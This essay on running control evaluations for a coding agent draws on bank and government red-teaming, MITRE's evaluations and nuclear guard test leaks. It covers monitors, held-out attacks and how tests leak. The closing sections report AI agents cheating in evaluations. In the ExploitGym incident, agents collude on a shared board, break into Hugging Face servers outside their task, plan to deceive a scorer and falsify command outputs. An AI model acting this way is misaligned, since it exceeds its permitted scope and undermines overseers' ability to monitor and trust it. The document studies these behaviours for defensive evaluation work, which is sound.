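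Red teams do not always like these sessions. Many have built tools that are hard to detect, and they may not be able to use a tool in a covert test once they have shown it to the defenders. SCYTHE reports success with separate groups for open exercises and unannounced tests, although many organisations can't afford both. Having two groups is cheaper with AI, since the company can run one copy of the stand-in for the open rounds and another, with different notes and plans, for the closed round.

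### Purple teaming in European bank tests

European bank tests use purple teaming at two points: as a last resort during the covert attack, and as a compulsory exercise after it.

The European Commission allows purple teaming during the attack only when the test threatens to damage data or disrupt important services, and the supervising authority has to agree first. The time spent on purple teaming counts towards the twelve-week minimum, so the bank does not have to restart the test.

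The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) gives examples of when this might happen. The blue team may have uncovered so much that the test can no longer stay secret, or it may have called the police. A real attack may have begun during the test, so the blue team needs to be able to tell the attackers from the testers. The blue team may also have guessed that it is being tested and stopped following its normal procedures.

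An alert alone is not enough reason to make an unannounced test open. The organisers can explain the alert with a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or tell the red team to wait until the defenders have calmed down. The ECB warns that teams often waste this pause by returning with the same methods the defenders have just caught. If the defenders have discovered one scenario, the organisers can make that one open and keep the others secret.

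Limited purple teaming can take three forms.

**Catch-and-release** suits the last stage of a test, when the blue team keeps detecting the red team and there is no time to find another way in. The two teams set up a private channel, where the blue team can ask whether the red team is responsible for suspicious activity it finds. If so, the blue team carries out the agreed response, which may be to release the computer or account it has just blocked so that the attack can continue. The blue team knows about the test but may not know its scenarios.

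In a **war game**, the defenders also know which flags the red team is trying to reach. The ECB suggests this format for tests that the blue team discovers very early.

**A joint proof of concept** replaces an attack that would be too dangerous or outside the agreed scope. The teams collect evidence that the attack would work, for example by trying part of it on a test system with dummy data.

Like leg-ups, these methods keep the test useful but change what the result means. If the stand-in gets the dummy file out after the company's staff have caught and released it three times, the safeguards have still stopped three attacks. The evaluators can use the rest of the run to study the last safeguard, but they should not report the run as a successful attack on the whole system.

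After the covert phase, the red team has four weeks to write its report, and the blue team then writes its own. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two teams must replay what each did and hold a purple-team exercise on topics they chose together. They can take alternative attacks, including ones that were too risky to carry out in secret, and either discuss them around a table or try them on the live systems.

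The ECB lists several kinds of failure that the teams might examine by repeating part of the attack. These categories also work well for sorting the coding agent's results.

| What happened in the covert test | An equivalent for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| The attack did not appear in the logs | Nothing records that the agent read the dummy file |
| The logs recorded it, but nobody detected it | The record exists, but the monitor does not flag it |
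| It caused an alert that staff handled badly | Staff close the alert as harmless |
| Staff responded, but the response did not work | Staff remove a permission the agent does not need |
| Staff closed the attacker's route, but too late or too narrowly to protect the target | Staff suspend one copy of the agent, and another releases the file |

The monitor's builders can fix the second failure, but assigning them the third would be a mistake because the monitor worked and the staff need better information or more time.

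### CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessment

US government agencies go through a similar sequence. A July 2024 advisory (AA24-193A) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes a test of a large federal organisation under the agency's SILENTSHIELD programme. The test ran for about eight months in 2023. For the first five months, the red team imitated a skilled foreign government without warning the defenders. It then told the defenders about the test and worked with them for three months.

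The red team got in through a web server with a known flaw and, separately, through a phishing email. It took over the organisation's entire Windows network and moved from there into a partner organisation. After reaching its main objectives, it began to imitate a wider range of attackers, many of them less sophisticated, to get the defenders' attention. When the red team revealed itself, the defenders had not asked CISA about any suspicious event and did not seem to be investigating.

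Security software had blocked several of the red team's tools, including the program in the phishing email, but analysts did not always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators had spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the network without the security team knowing. If CISA had recorded only that the red team won, it would have missed these problems, which the organisation could fix without buying anything.

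During the three months of joint work, CISA did not tell the defenders which computers it had entered or what its files were called. It wanted them to develop their own ways of finding intruders, and a list of file names would have helped them find only this one. CISA met the technical staff every week, suggested ways to detect types of behaviour and explained why existing rules had failed. The defenders began to respond faster to known techniques and uncovered methods they had previously missed. They knew that a red team was in the network, so this is good evidence that they learned something but weaker evidence of how they would have coped with another unannounced intrusion.

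CISA also found the problem that MITRE had met in its second game. Regular practice against an internal red team had made the defenders better at catching that team's familiar methods, but CISA's red team avoided nearly all their detection rules. After finding one of CISA's malicious programs, the defenders wrote a rule that caught several similar ones but none from the other six families of tools CISA was using.

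Secrecy also complicated the response to the flaw in the web server. Because the flaw was dangerous in itself, CISA promptly told its trusted contacts in the organisation, but they took more than two weeks to have it repaired. An unknown third party also exploited the flaw. The coding-agent evaluators should decide beforehand whom to tell about a weakness that the real agent could exploit immediately, because they cannot leave it open for several weeks just to keep the test secret.

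### Which should come first

Orchilles and Piazza would start with an open exercise. Piazza has worked on corporate red teams for more than five years, in government, healthcare and technology, and says the same thing happens everywhere. The company sets up a red team, which finds weaknesses faster than the defenders can fix them. The backlog grows and relations between the teams worsen until managers ask them to cooperate. Orchilles and Piazza conclude that the teams may as well cooperate from the beginning, and move on to covert tests once the defenders can detect common techniques.

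They present this as personal experience and warn that other organisations may differ. Orchilles also helped write SCYTHE's framework, so it is not independent support for their view. In any case, the framework allows either order, listing purple-team exercises both as preparation for a covert test and as a way to review the test's results.

European regulators require the covert attack first, and the ECB says that purple teaming must not replace it. The two sides disagree partly because they have different organisations in mind. Orchilles and Piazza are advising companies that are setting up a red team. The European rules are for important financial firms, and a bank with a working security department has less need to start with an open exercise. The authorities also consider a firm's technical maturity when deciding whether to require a test.

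The SILENTSHIELD assessment gives some support to each side. A few open sessions would probably have exposed the narrow detection rules and the missing logs with much less effort than five months of covert attack. But everyone at an open session is looking for alerts, so the organisation might have confirmed that its software raised them and still not noticed that its analysts didn't always read them on an ordinary day.

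The company with the coding agent should start with open rounds, because its monitor is new and will have simple faults. It makes little sense to spend weeks on a closed round only to find that the monitor never receives half the agent's actions. The company should run the closed round afterwards and use only its results in the safety case as a measurement of how well the safeguards work.

### Why open rounds cannot measure a defence

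According to the *Purple Team Interacting Poster Walkthrough* from SANS, a security training organisation, a purple team aims to improve the blue team's performance, while a red team aims to assess it. In *MEGA-PT*, a game-theoretic model of penetration testing, Ge and Zhu (2024) express this difference as two mathematical problems. In red teaming, the attacker looks for the best response to a fixed defence, whereas in purple teaming the defender chooses a defence while anticipating the attacker's best response to it.

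Ge and Zhu give each side its own payoffs. The problems are simpler if both sides care only about whether the harm happens. The probability of harm from strategy *s*, written *h*(*s*) earlier, then becomes *h*(*s*, *d*), where *d* stands for the safeguards. A red team wants to find

max over *s* of *h*(*s*, *d*), with *d* fixed,

and a purple team wants to find the *d* that makes this maximum as small as possible.

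In practice, the purple team sees only a small set of attacks and adjusts *d* until those attacks fail. The maximum over that set may then be close to zero, but the maximum over all strategies can still be much higher. The team can't tell from the open session whether it is, because the session tests *d* on the same attacks the team used to adjust it.

Suppose the stand-in tries 20 attacks in an open round and the monitor misses eight. The monitor's builders make eight changes, and it catches all 20 when the stand-in tries them again. If all the changes are sound, the monitor will also catch slightly different versions of the attacks. If four of the changes work only on the exact attacks the builders saw, it will miss at least four of the new versions. The final score in the open round is 20 out of 20 in either case.

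The participants also behave unusually. The staff know when the attack will happen and roughly what to look for, and the stand-in explains its plans to the defenders, which no hostile agent would do.

The evaluators should still record the results of open rounds. If the monitor misses an attack its builders have just watched, the evaluators don't need an unannounced test to show that the defence is weak.

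### Repeating the same attack

A bank can surprise its blue team with a particular attack only once, because after the replay the defenders know how it worked. Another covert test would take at least twelve more weeks. The bank can still repeat individual techniques, though without surprise, and SCYTHE expects teams to do this many times while they adjust their detection rules.

Much of the coding agent's defence is software, and a monitor retains nothing from earlier tests unless it is designed to. The evaluators can restore the repositories, the monitor and the stand-in's notes to an earlier state before each run of the attack. They can run it 200 times, change one safeguard, and run it another 200 times.

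They can also record an attack once and feed the record to several versions of the monitor. Every version sees the same actions, so the results can differ only because of differences between the versions or randomness in the monitor itself. Suppose the old version misses 30 of 200 recorded attacks and the new one misses 12. That net improvement of 18 could consist of 22 newly caught attacks and four newly missed ones. The builders need to look at those four, because the update may have broken something.

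However, if the new monitor blocks the stand-in at the third step, a recording cannot show what the stand-in would have tried next. The evaluators therefore also need live runs, in which the stand-in can change its plan. These runs will vary even from the same starting point. Recordings are still better for comparing monitors, but live runs give a better estimate of how often the file gets out.

After the closed round, the evaluators can also run its attacks against a saved version of the monitor from before the open rounds, to see how much the open rounds improved the monitor. A bank would have to surprise its staff with the same attack twice to learn this.

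None of this applies to the staff who answer the alerts, because they remember past attacks just as a bank's analysts do. The evaluators can show them the same attack many times for training, but can measure their reaction to a surprise only a few times. The evaluators should save those surprise tests for the closed round and use the software tests beforehand to work out which attacks are worth the staff's time.

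### A schedule for the coding agent

The company could plan its test as follows. The lengths are only examples, and a team with a more complicated monitor may need longer.

| Time | What happens | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–6 | Three open rounds of two weeks each, in a copy of the repositories. Each round includes old attacks and some new ones. | Evaluators, the monitor's builders and the alert staff |
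| Week 7 | The evaluators rerun all the open attacks and a large sample of honest tasks. The builders repair anything that has broken. | The same people |
| Start of week 8 | The company freezes the safeguards. | Everyone knows about the freeze |
| A period that begins on a random date in weeks 9–20 | The closed round takes place in the working repositories, among real tasks. | Only the evaluators, the outside reviewer and the stand-in |
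| Within two weeks of the end | The evaluators reveal the test. Both sides write down what they did and saw, replay the attacks and hold a closing open session. | Everyone involved |

The freeze covers the access limits, the monitor's instructions, the level of suspicion that triggers an alert and the procedures staff follow. If the monitor runs on another company's model, the evaluators need a fixed version of it, because an update halfway through the test would split the results between two monitors and leave too few for either.

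An unusual freeze would also warn the staff that a test was coming. The company can avoid this by freezing the safeguards every few months, whether or not a test follows. A random starting date also helps.

If someone finds a serious weakness during the freeze, the company should fix it. The evaluators then count the results from before and after the fix separately, and may have to extend the closed round to get enough attempts against the fixed version.

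When a staff member confirms that the stand-in is attacking, the evaluators end that run as planned. They can then apply MITRE's rule and take that person off alert duty for the rest of the closed round, so that the others don't find out. With only a few staff, this may not be possible for long, so the evaluators should start with the attacks that most need an unsuspecting person and leave those that mainly test the monitor for later.

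Staff who took part in the open rounds can work during the closed round, since the company would also rely on trained people in normal use. But at least some shifts should include someone who missed the open rounds. Strom and colleagues recommend occasionally using analysts who have no experience with the detection rules, to check that success does not depend on what the people who wrote the rules know. The company will eventually have new employees who must understand the monitor's alerts without having watched the attacks.

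The closing session will probably lead to more changes. The closed round measured the frozen version, so the company cannot claim the same result for the new one, even if every change looks like an improvement. It can rerun the recorded attacks immediately to check for obvious damage, and test the new version in the next closed round.

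## Keeping defenders from preparing for the test

A closed round measures the safeguards fairly only if their builders don't know which attacks are coming. Since 2018, however, MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, the programme behind the APT29 plan, have tested commercial security products against an attacker that MITRE names months in advance. Most of these products watch an organisation's computers for signs of an intruder and can block what they find.

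### How a round works

MITRE selects an attacker, writes an emulation plan and builds the tools, according to MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview*. The vendors know which attacker MITRE will emulate, and they receive a document that sets out the scope of the test and the techniques it may include. In an interview quoted on MITRE's *Dark Reading* page, the programme's technical lead, Lex Crumpton, says that vendors do not know which of those techniques MITRE will use.

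Each vendor installs its product in a network that MITRE has built, and MITRE carries out the attack. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, describe two kinds of test. In a detection test the attack runs to the end, and in a protection test the product may stop it. For every step of a detection test, MITRE records the best result the product achieved:

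- **None:** the product has no data showing that the step happened.
- **Telemetry:** it recorded the event but did not judge it malicious.
- **General:** it flagged the event as malicious, without the reason or the method.
- **Tactic:** it also identified the attacker's goal.
- **Technique:** it also identified the method.

Vendors may adjust their products during MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. In 2024 they had a day for changes and retests between the detection and protection tests, according to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. MITRE marks any detection that depended on such a change. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) advises readers not to judge a product by these detections, because a real security team cannot ask an intruder to repeat a step. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, similarly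 says that a marked detection shows only that the vendor can make its product catch an attack the vendor already knows about.

MITRE then publishes the results for each step, but no scores or rankings. Vendors calculate their own percentages and put them in advertisements.

### What happened to the scores

The figures for the first four rounds come from Shen and colleagues. The later figures and all the averages come from Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025).

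| Round | Attackers emulated | Vendors | Average detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 | |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 | |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | 75% |
| 2023 | Turla | 29 | 73% |
| 2024 | CL0P, LockBit and North Korean groups | 19 | Below 50% for two-thirds of vendors |
| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | Nearly 100% |

Other counts for 2023 are slightly higher, at 30 or 31, perhaps because some include vendors that signed up and then dropped out.

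The jump in the average in 2025 may not mean that products improved, because the average can also rise when weak participants stay away. Techzine reports that this happened, but some strong participants left too, so it may not explain the whole jump.

The average also depends on what counts as a detection. IT-Administrator analyzed the 2025 data and counted only detections at the two highest levels that required no change of settings. By this standard, the median product detected 33 of the 90 steps and the weakest detected 10. One product detected nothing in the scenario based on cloud services and stolen identities, although it detected 23 of 28 steps in the other scenario.

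Vendors have used the same freedom in their advertising. After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed to have detected all 20 steps of the attack. Shen and colleagues point out that those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of these and raised no alarm for another 88, so it raised an alarm for 64 (37%).

Three products reached 89 or 90 detections in IT-Administrator's strict count. They raised no false alarms, so they had not simply flagged everything, and they may be excellent. But because their makers had months to prepare for two named attackers, the result does not show how the products would have done against an unannounced attacker.

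### Settings that no customer could use

A vendor that only wants to detect more steps can make its product so sensitive that no customer could keep up with the alerts. Forrester says that in past rounds some products issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario.

In 2024 MITRE therefore added harmless activity to the attacks, recorded false alarms, and published the number of alerts in each scenario. Palo Alto Networks counts 20 harmless actions in the detection tests and 30 in the protection tests. Even after these changes, some vendors still turned all kinds of background noise into alerts, according to Techzine. IT-Administrator cites Forrester's finding that one product raised more than a million alerts across three scenarios.

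*Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals* (Chelmo, 2026) uses the term "MITRE Mode" for a product specially tuned for the test. Chelmo also alleges that in 2023 many vendors loaded a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool into their products, which could then recognise the tool itself. Chelmo is a marketing director at the security company Exabeam and offers no evidence for this. Chelmo recommends that the tester buy the ordinary version of the product from a reseller, which is sensible whether or not the allegation is true.

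AI evaluators can keep a monitor's builders from preparing by testing the monitor already running in the company's repositories, instead of a copy the builders supply for the test.

### Why three large vendors left

Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round that June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, says Microsoft wanted to put all its resources into its own security programme and new products. Palo Alto Networks (2025) gives a similar reason and adds that its product had identified every technique in the previous two rounds. A company with a perfect result has little to gain from another expensive test and could score lower.

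MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, partly agrees with the vendors. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Clancy says that taking part requires a lot of staff and time, and that MITRE may have gone too far in trying to make each round harder than the last. A forum in which vendors helped set the objectives had also lapsed. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which stayed in, is more critical, saying the tests have become "vendor theater" in which companies spend heavily on publicity instead of better security.

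The argument for the open format is that preparation is part of the purpose. Clancy says vendors can upgrade their products before the test and after seeing the results. Even in its withdrawal notice, Microsoft says the evaluations were instrumental in improving its products. Crumpton describes the programme as closer to purple teaming than to grading.

Shen and colleagues found that the share of attack steps visible to one vendor, AhnLab, rose from 52% in the 2020 round to 76% in the 2022 round, and that most other products also improved. But the two rounds emulated different attackers, and Clancy warns against comparing one year with another. I think the defence is sound within limits. A vendor that learns to detect a technique because it expects MITRE to use it has still learned to detect it, and customers benefit if the new rule works at normal settings. But the same result doesn't show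 that the product would catch an attacker it had not prepared for.

### The 2026 round and its rivals

MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertises two changes for the next round, "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results", but does not define either. The first would make it harder for each vendor to choose its own percentage, and the second suggests that vendors will have less influence over what counts as a detection. No results from the round had appeared by early December 2026. MITRE released the previous year's results on 10 December.

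Meanwhile, some former participants have turned to another test. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and others have joined PIVOT, a test by the British company SE Labs that follows whole attacks and records how far each one gets. Palo Alto Networks evidently still accepts outside testing. SE Labs expects to publish its results in January 2027.

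Other testers tell vendors less, though such secrecy is easy to lose. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention & Response (EPR) Test 2025* says that vendors receive no information in advance.

### The guards who saw the test

Y-12 is a nuclear weapons site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that stores enriched uranium. Its guards practise against mock attackers. On 26 June 2003 they won all four scenarios they faced, though computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two.

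The site's manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, found that two participating guards had watched the simulations the day before. The order of the attacks was still secret, but certain events in the simulations would have let a guard recognize which scenario had begun. Both guards denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

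The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, which revealed the building and wall the attackers would choose and whether they would use a diversion. In one exercise, guards reportedly had such information about three weeks ahead and made special plans. Others said that managers had swapped in their best-prepared people, or had parked trucks where the defenders would need cover. The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it, and two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied passing on secrets.

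Their explanation was that Wackenhut trained its guards on the site's weakest points, the same points the tests attacked. This may well be true of some of the training. Good preparation for a real attack can look exactly like preparation for a leaked test, so evaluators cannot rely on telling the two apart afterwards.

Wackenhut also helped plan the tests its own guards had to pass. The inspectors recommended that the department reconsider this arrangement and add more barriers between planners and defenders.

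Friedman (2012), in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*, investigated another leak, which happened in 2012 during an inspection that followed a break-in at Y-12. *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that the government had sent a written test for the guards to the site's main contractor in an encrypted email. The contractor forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, and it eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid". The guards said they had not noticed the heading, which identified the document as a test key. The email did not tell the recipient to keep the test secret. Encryption could not prevent the leak, because each person who passed the test on had a readable copy.

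### Who may see the attacks

At the company with the coding agent, the monitor's builders may read the description of the attacker. Like MITRE's scope document, it shows them what to defend against without revealing the test. If they prepare for everything an attacker of that kind could do, the safeguards actually improve.

The held-out attacks need much tighter control. Each is a plan for getting the dummy file out, and the stand-in can change the plan as it goes. The evaluators should list by name the people who may open the plans, and mark every copy as restricted to them. The builders, the alert staff and their managers stay off the list until the closed round is over. Managers count as defenders because the Y-12 leaks allegedly came through management.

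Software can also leak a test. The evaluators should not store the test plans in a repository that the coding agent can read, because the builders may be using the same agent to improve the monitor. If an outside company supplies the monitor's model, its contract should forbid it from training on records of the test. On a larger scale, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has started a programme that tests AI models on data held in a closed environment, to keep the data out of training sets.

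The builders also learned the name of the dummy file in the open rounds. The evaluators should plant a file with a different name for the closed round, or a rule that matches the old name could decide the result.

Finally, the evaluators can treat an unexpectedly good result with suspicion, as the Y-12 manager did. In the open rounds, they record how often the monitor catches an attack it hasn't seen before. Suppose the rate is 60%, and the monitor then catches all 20 held-out attacks. A monitor that still caught 60% would do this about once in 27,000 tries, and even one that had improved to 85% would do it only about once in 26. Either the monitor has improved enormously or something is wrong, so the evaluators should check who opened the plans before they accept the result.

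### When the safeguards freeze

The company has already planned a freeze before the closed round. It should draw the final attacks by lot only after the freeze, so that nobody can tune the safeguards to the selection.

A freeze does not stop the company from creating its own version of "MITRE Mode", because the builders know a test will come eventually and could make the monitor very suspicious just before the freeze. The evaluators should record how many alerts the frozen monitor raises on honest work and whether staff have time to read them. If the company later relaxes the settings because staff can't keep up, the test result no longer applies.

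Control evaluations would benefit from a day of retests like MITRE's after the closed round. The builders would change the monitor, the stand-in would repeat an attack that had succeeded, and the evaluators would mark the new result as obtained after a change.

### How many attacks to hold out

A company whose monitor stops the same attack 200 times learns a lot about that attack but very little about others. The evaluators should therefore count families of attacks rather than runs, treating two attacks as one family if a single change to the safeguards would probably stop both. They should make each family entirely open or entirely held out, because a builder who has seen one attack in a family knows something about the rest.

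If *n* families come from the same source and none succeeds, the company can be 95% confident that the success rate of such attacks is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This bound is 45% for 5 families, 26% for 10, 14% for 20 and 5% for 59. The calculation assumes the families are a random sample of what this red team can think of, and it does not bound the success rate of the best attack a scheming model might find.

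Held-out attacks also show how much the builders have tuned the monitor to the attacks they saw. Suppose the red team prepares 60 families of attacks, and the evaluators randomly assign 30 to the open rounds, 20 to the closed round and 10 to a reserve. After the last open round, the monitor catches 29 of the 30 open attacks. In the closed round it catches 12 of 20. Because the assignment was random, the two groups were probably about equally hard to begin with, so most of the gap between 97% and 60% comes from preparation for particular attacks, which can happen without anyone cheating.

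If only five attacks had been held out and the monitor had caught three, its catch rate would also be 60%, but that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. For the coding agent, 20 attack families seem a reasonable minimum. A company that wants to claim an attack success rate below 5% needs about 60 families, all of which have to fail.

### When a held-out attack is used up

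An attack can't be reused once someone who can change the safeguards knows how it works, which in practice happens after one closed round. If the attack succeeded, the company has to tell the builders so they can fix the weakness. If the safeguards stopped it, the staff who handled the alert have usually seen it.

Even a total score gives the builders information about the held-out attacks. Suppose they try ten versions of the monitor on the same 20 attacks, learn only how many each version caught, and keep the best. If every version really catches 60% and their results vary independently, the best will typically catch about 15 of the 20. The company would then report 75% for a monitor that really catches 60%. So each set of held-out attacks should produce one score for one frozen version.

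Used attacks then join the familiar ones in the open rounds. With two closed rounds, the company needs 40 new families a year. Preparing them is a real burden, much as it is for MITRE, which has to prepare new attackers for each round. The reserve covers accidents, such as a leaked plan or an urgent repair during the closed round, after which the evaluators need fresh attacks for the repaired version.

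### Who chooses the final attacks

The monitor's builders should not choose the attacks used to test it, even if everyone trusts them completely. People defend against the attacks they have thought of. If the builders also write the test, it will contain mostly those attacks, and the monitor will pass because it was designed to catch them. The builders' jobs or bonuses may also depend on the result, which makes an honest choice harder.

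A serious objection to separating the builders from the red team is that the builders know the monitor best, and a red team that never hears from them may waste its time on the monitor's strongest parts. The company can use their knowledge without giving them control of the test. Before the freeze, the builders give the red team a written list of the weaknesses that worry them, and the red team does not tell them which ones it will use. The outside reviewer watches the draw and checks that the final selection does not avoid those weaknesses.

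Even when the builders and the red team work separately, they may end up with many of the same attacks if both ask the same AI model for ideas. Before the draw, the evaluators should compare the builders' practice attacks with the red team's final ones and remove from the final list any family that the builders have already practised against. They should do this without the builders' help, since helping would show the builders the test.

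## Keeping attackers from winning or losing for the wrong reasons

Even with secret attacks and frozen safeguards, the outcome of a run can depend on something other than how good the safeguards are. If the defence recognises the test rather than the attack, the attacker loses for the wrong reason and the safeguards look better than they are. The safeguards look worse than they are when an attacker wins by exploiting a flaw in the test that the real setting lacks. Evaluators can't count on these errors to cancel out.

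### When security software recognises the tool

MITRE's Caldera runs emulated attacks through a small program on each target computer. Zilberman and colleagues say that the defences should ideally detect the emulated attack but not the program that delivers it.

Orbinato, Feliciano and colleagues (2023), in *Laccolith*, measured how far Caldera is from that ideal. They tried to install its program on a Windows computer 20 times against each of five popular antivirus products, and every product caught it every time. They then tried again only against Windows Defender, using a toolkit to hide the program and dismissing one of Windows' own warnings by hand. The program got past Defender in about 5 of 20 attempts.

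They also ran 13 scripted attacks with the program already in place. Nine ran to the end against all five products, including one that imitated ransomware by copying out sensitive files and then encrypting them. An organiser who had simply launched Caldera would have recorded a perfect defence against this ransomware attack, even though none of the products stopped it once it was running. Catching a well-known tool has some value because real intruders sometimes use one, but it is weak evidence of how a product would perform against an intruder using an unfamiliar program.

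Orbinato and colleagues built their own tool, also called Laccolith, to get around the problem. It installed itself in 90 of 100 attempts, with 17 to 19 successes out of 20 for each product, and they attributed the failures to crashes rather than detection. Once installed, it completed all four of its attacks against every product. They wrote these attacks from scratch and matched them to Caldera's only in overall strategy, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

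Laccolith can also give attackers an unfair advantage. It relies on control over the exercise's virtual machines, which organisers have and most intruders lack, and it can hide the attack as well as the tool. A product may therefore miss an attack that no ordinary intruder could have hidden. The organiser can choose which actions stay visible, and a fair test would hide the tool but leave the attacker's actions as exposed as a real intruder's would be.

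### Attack records that look unlike honest work

An AI monitor can pick up on signs of a test even though it has no list of known attack tools. Suppose two engineers write all the tasks for the coding agent's closed round in full sentences, while the company's real tasks are hasty one-line notes. Suppose also that the stand-in's runs last twice as long as ordinary ones. A monitor that flags long runs with well-written tasks would then score well without judging whether anything harmful happened.

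*AgentDrift* (2026) checks for this problem in its collection of 12,536 synthetic records of AI agents, some of them hijacked by text an attacker had planted. Of the 7,036 planted texts, 99.7% were unique, but a count of short word sequences showed that many followed the same patterns. A detector could also learn the web domains and sums of money that appeared in the attacks, so *AgentDrift* recommends masking these during testing. Suspicious keywords were less of a problem because they appeared in a larger share of the difficult harmless records than of the successful attacks.

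The company can run a similar check before the closed round, while it can still rewrite the tasks. The evaluators collect equal numbers of attack records and honest records and remove the steps that make the attacks harmful. They keep surface features such as length, number of steps, time of day and task wording. They train a simple classifier on half of the records and have it sort the other half. With 200 records to sort, guessing would get about 100 right and rarely more than 114. If the classifier gets 168 right, the monitor could also use surface features alone to tell attacks from honest work that often.

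A person can do this too. The evaluators show a colleague who knows nothing about the attacks 40 pairs of trimmed records and ask which one in each pair came from the test, and why. Someone guessing would get 27 or more right about one time in 50. The colleague's reasons are often more useful than the score, because the evaluators can use them to work out what to fix.

Some differences between attacks and honest work are fair for the monitor to use. For example, an attack may need more steps because the attacker has to search for the file, and a real hostile agent would show the same difference. Evaluators should remove the differences that come from how they made the test. Sometimes they won't be able to tell which kind a difference is, because nobody has records of a real scheming model to compare with. They can then pair each attack with an honest run that shares the doubtful feature and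 check whether the monitor still tells them apart.

During the closed round itself, the company can use something like a placebo. The evaluators launch some runs exactly as they launch the attacks, with the same kind of account and the same task writers, but have the stand-in do only honest work. Suppose the monitor flags 3% of ordinary jobs, 40% of the placebo runs and 70% of the attacks. Something about the test is setting it off. If that something and the harmful behaviour trigger alerts independently, the monitor would catch a share *x* of attacks that lacked the telltale signs, where

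1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − *x*) = 0.70,

which gives *x* = 50%. The company would have reported 70%.

### Advantages that exist only in the test

The evaluators recorded the information they deliberately gave the stand-in, but information it learns by accident is more of a problem. For instance, its notes from an open round may still list the code changes that staff planned to check, or the test instructions may mention the folder where the evaluators keep a spare copy of the dummy file.

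Models also look for shortcuts without being prompted to. The UK AI Security Institute defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal in a way the task was not meant to allow. In its tests of five leading models, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In tests by the independent evaluator METR (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task.

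Setup errors can push a model towards such behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task the institute had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Setup errors can also help the attacker directly, as the unintended access did in the Zero Energy test.

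A control evaluation needs a narrower definition of cheating than AISI's. The stand-in's job is to break the company's rules, so getting around an access limit is a legitimate attack. The stand-in cheats only if it exploits the test itself. For example, if the evaluators count a success whenever a log records that the dummy file has left, the stand-in may find it easier to falsify the log than to release the file. The evaluators should therefore check for the file at its destination.

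### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through a known weakness and retrieve a secret string, or flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work in isolation.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents had improvised a message board in a shared store of software packages, and these 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed there, compared with 22% of the test.

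Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts more than 70,000 messages and files that the roughly 1,200 agents on the board sent each other between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way, so they began to look for a way to deceive it.

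The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents were looking for traces of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scoring worked. About 700 agents joined in, running code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloading four private code repositories. Many recognised that this was outside their task. Redwood Research quotes one agent's reasoning: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

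OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for the solutions. Some probably were, but agents that could already produce the flags had little need of solutions, so the explanation given by Wijk and colleagues fits the sequence of events better. Their evidence has weaknesses too. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long records, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

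The agents worked hard to understand a scorer that did not exist in the form they imagined. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any check of how an agent got its flag, so an agent that cheated would have passed. A pass would then no longer have shown that a model could exploit the weakness in its task. Agents also shared their discoveries, and some sacrificed their own chances to gather information for the others, so the runs were not separate measurements.

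Agents had also falsified what a command appeared to do or return in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs that Wijk and colleagues found in the records OpenAI gave them. In any case, evaluators should keep a copy of the logs where the attacker cannot reach it.

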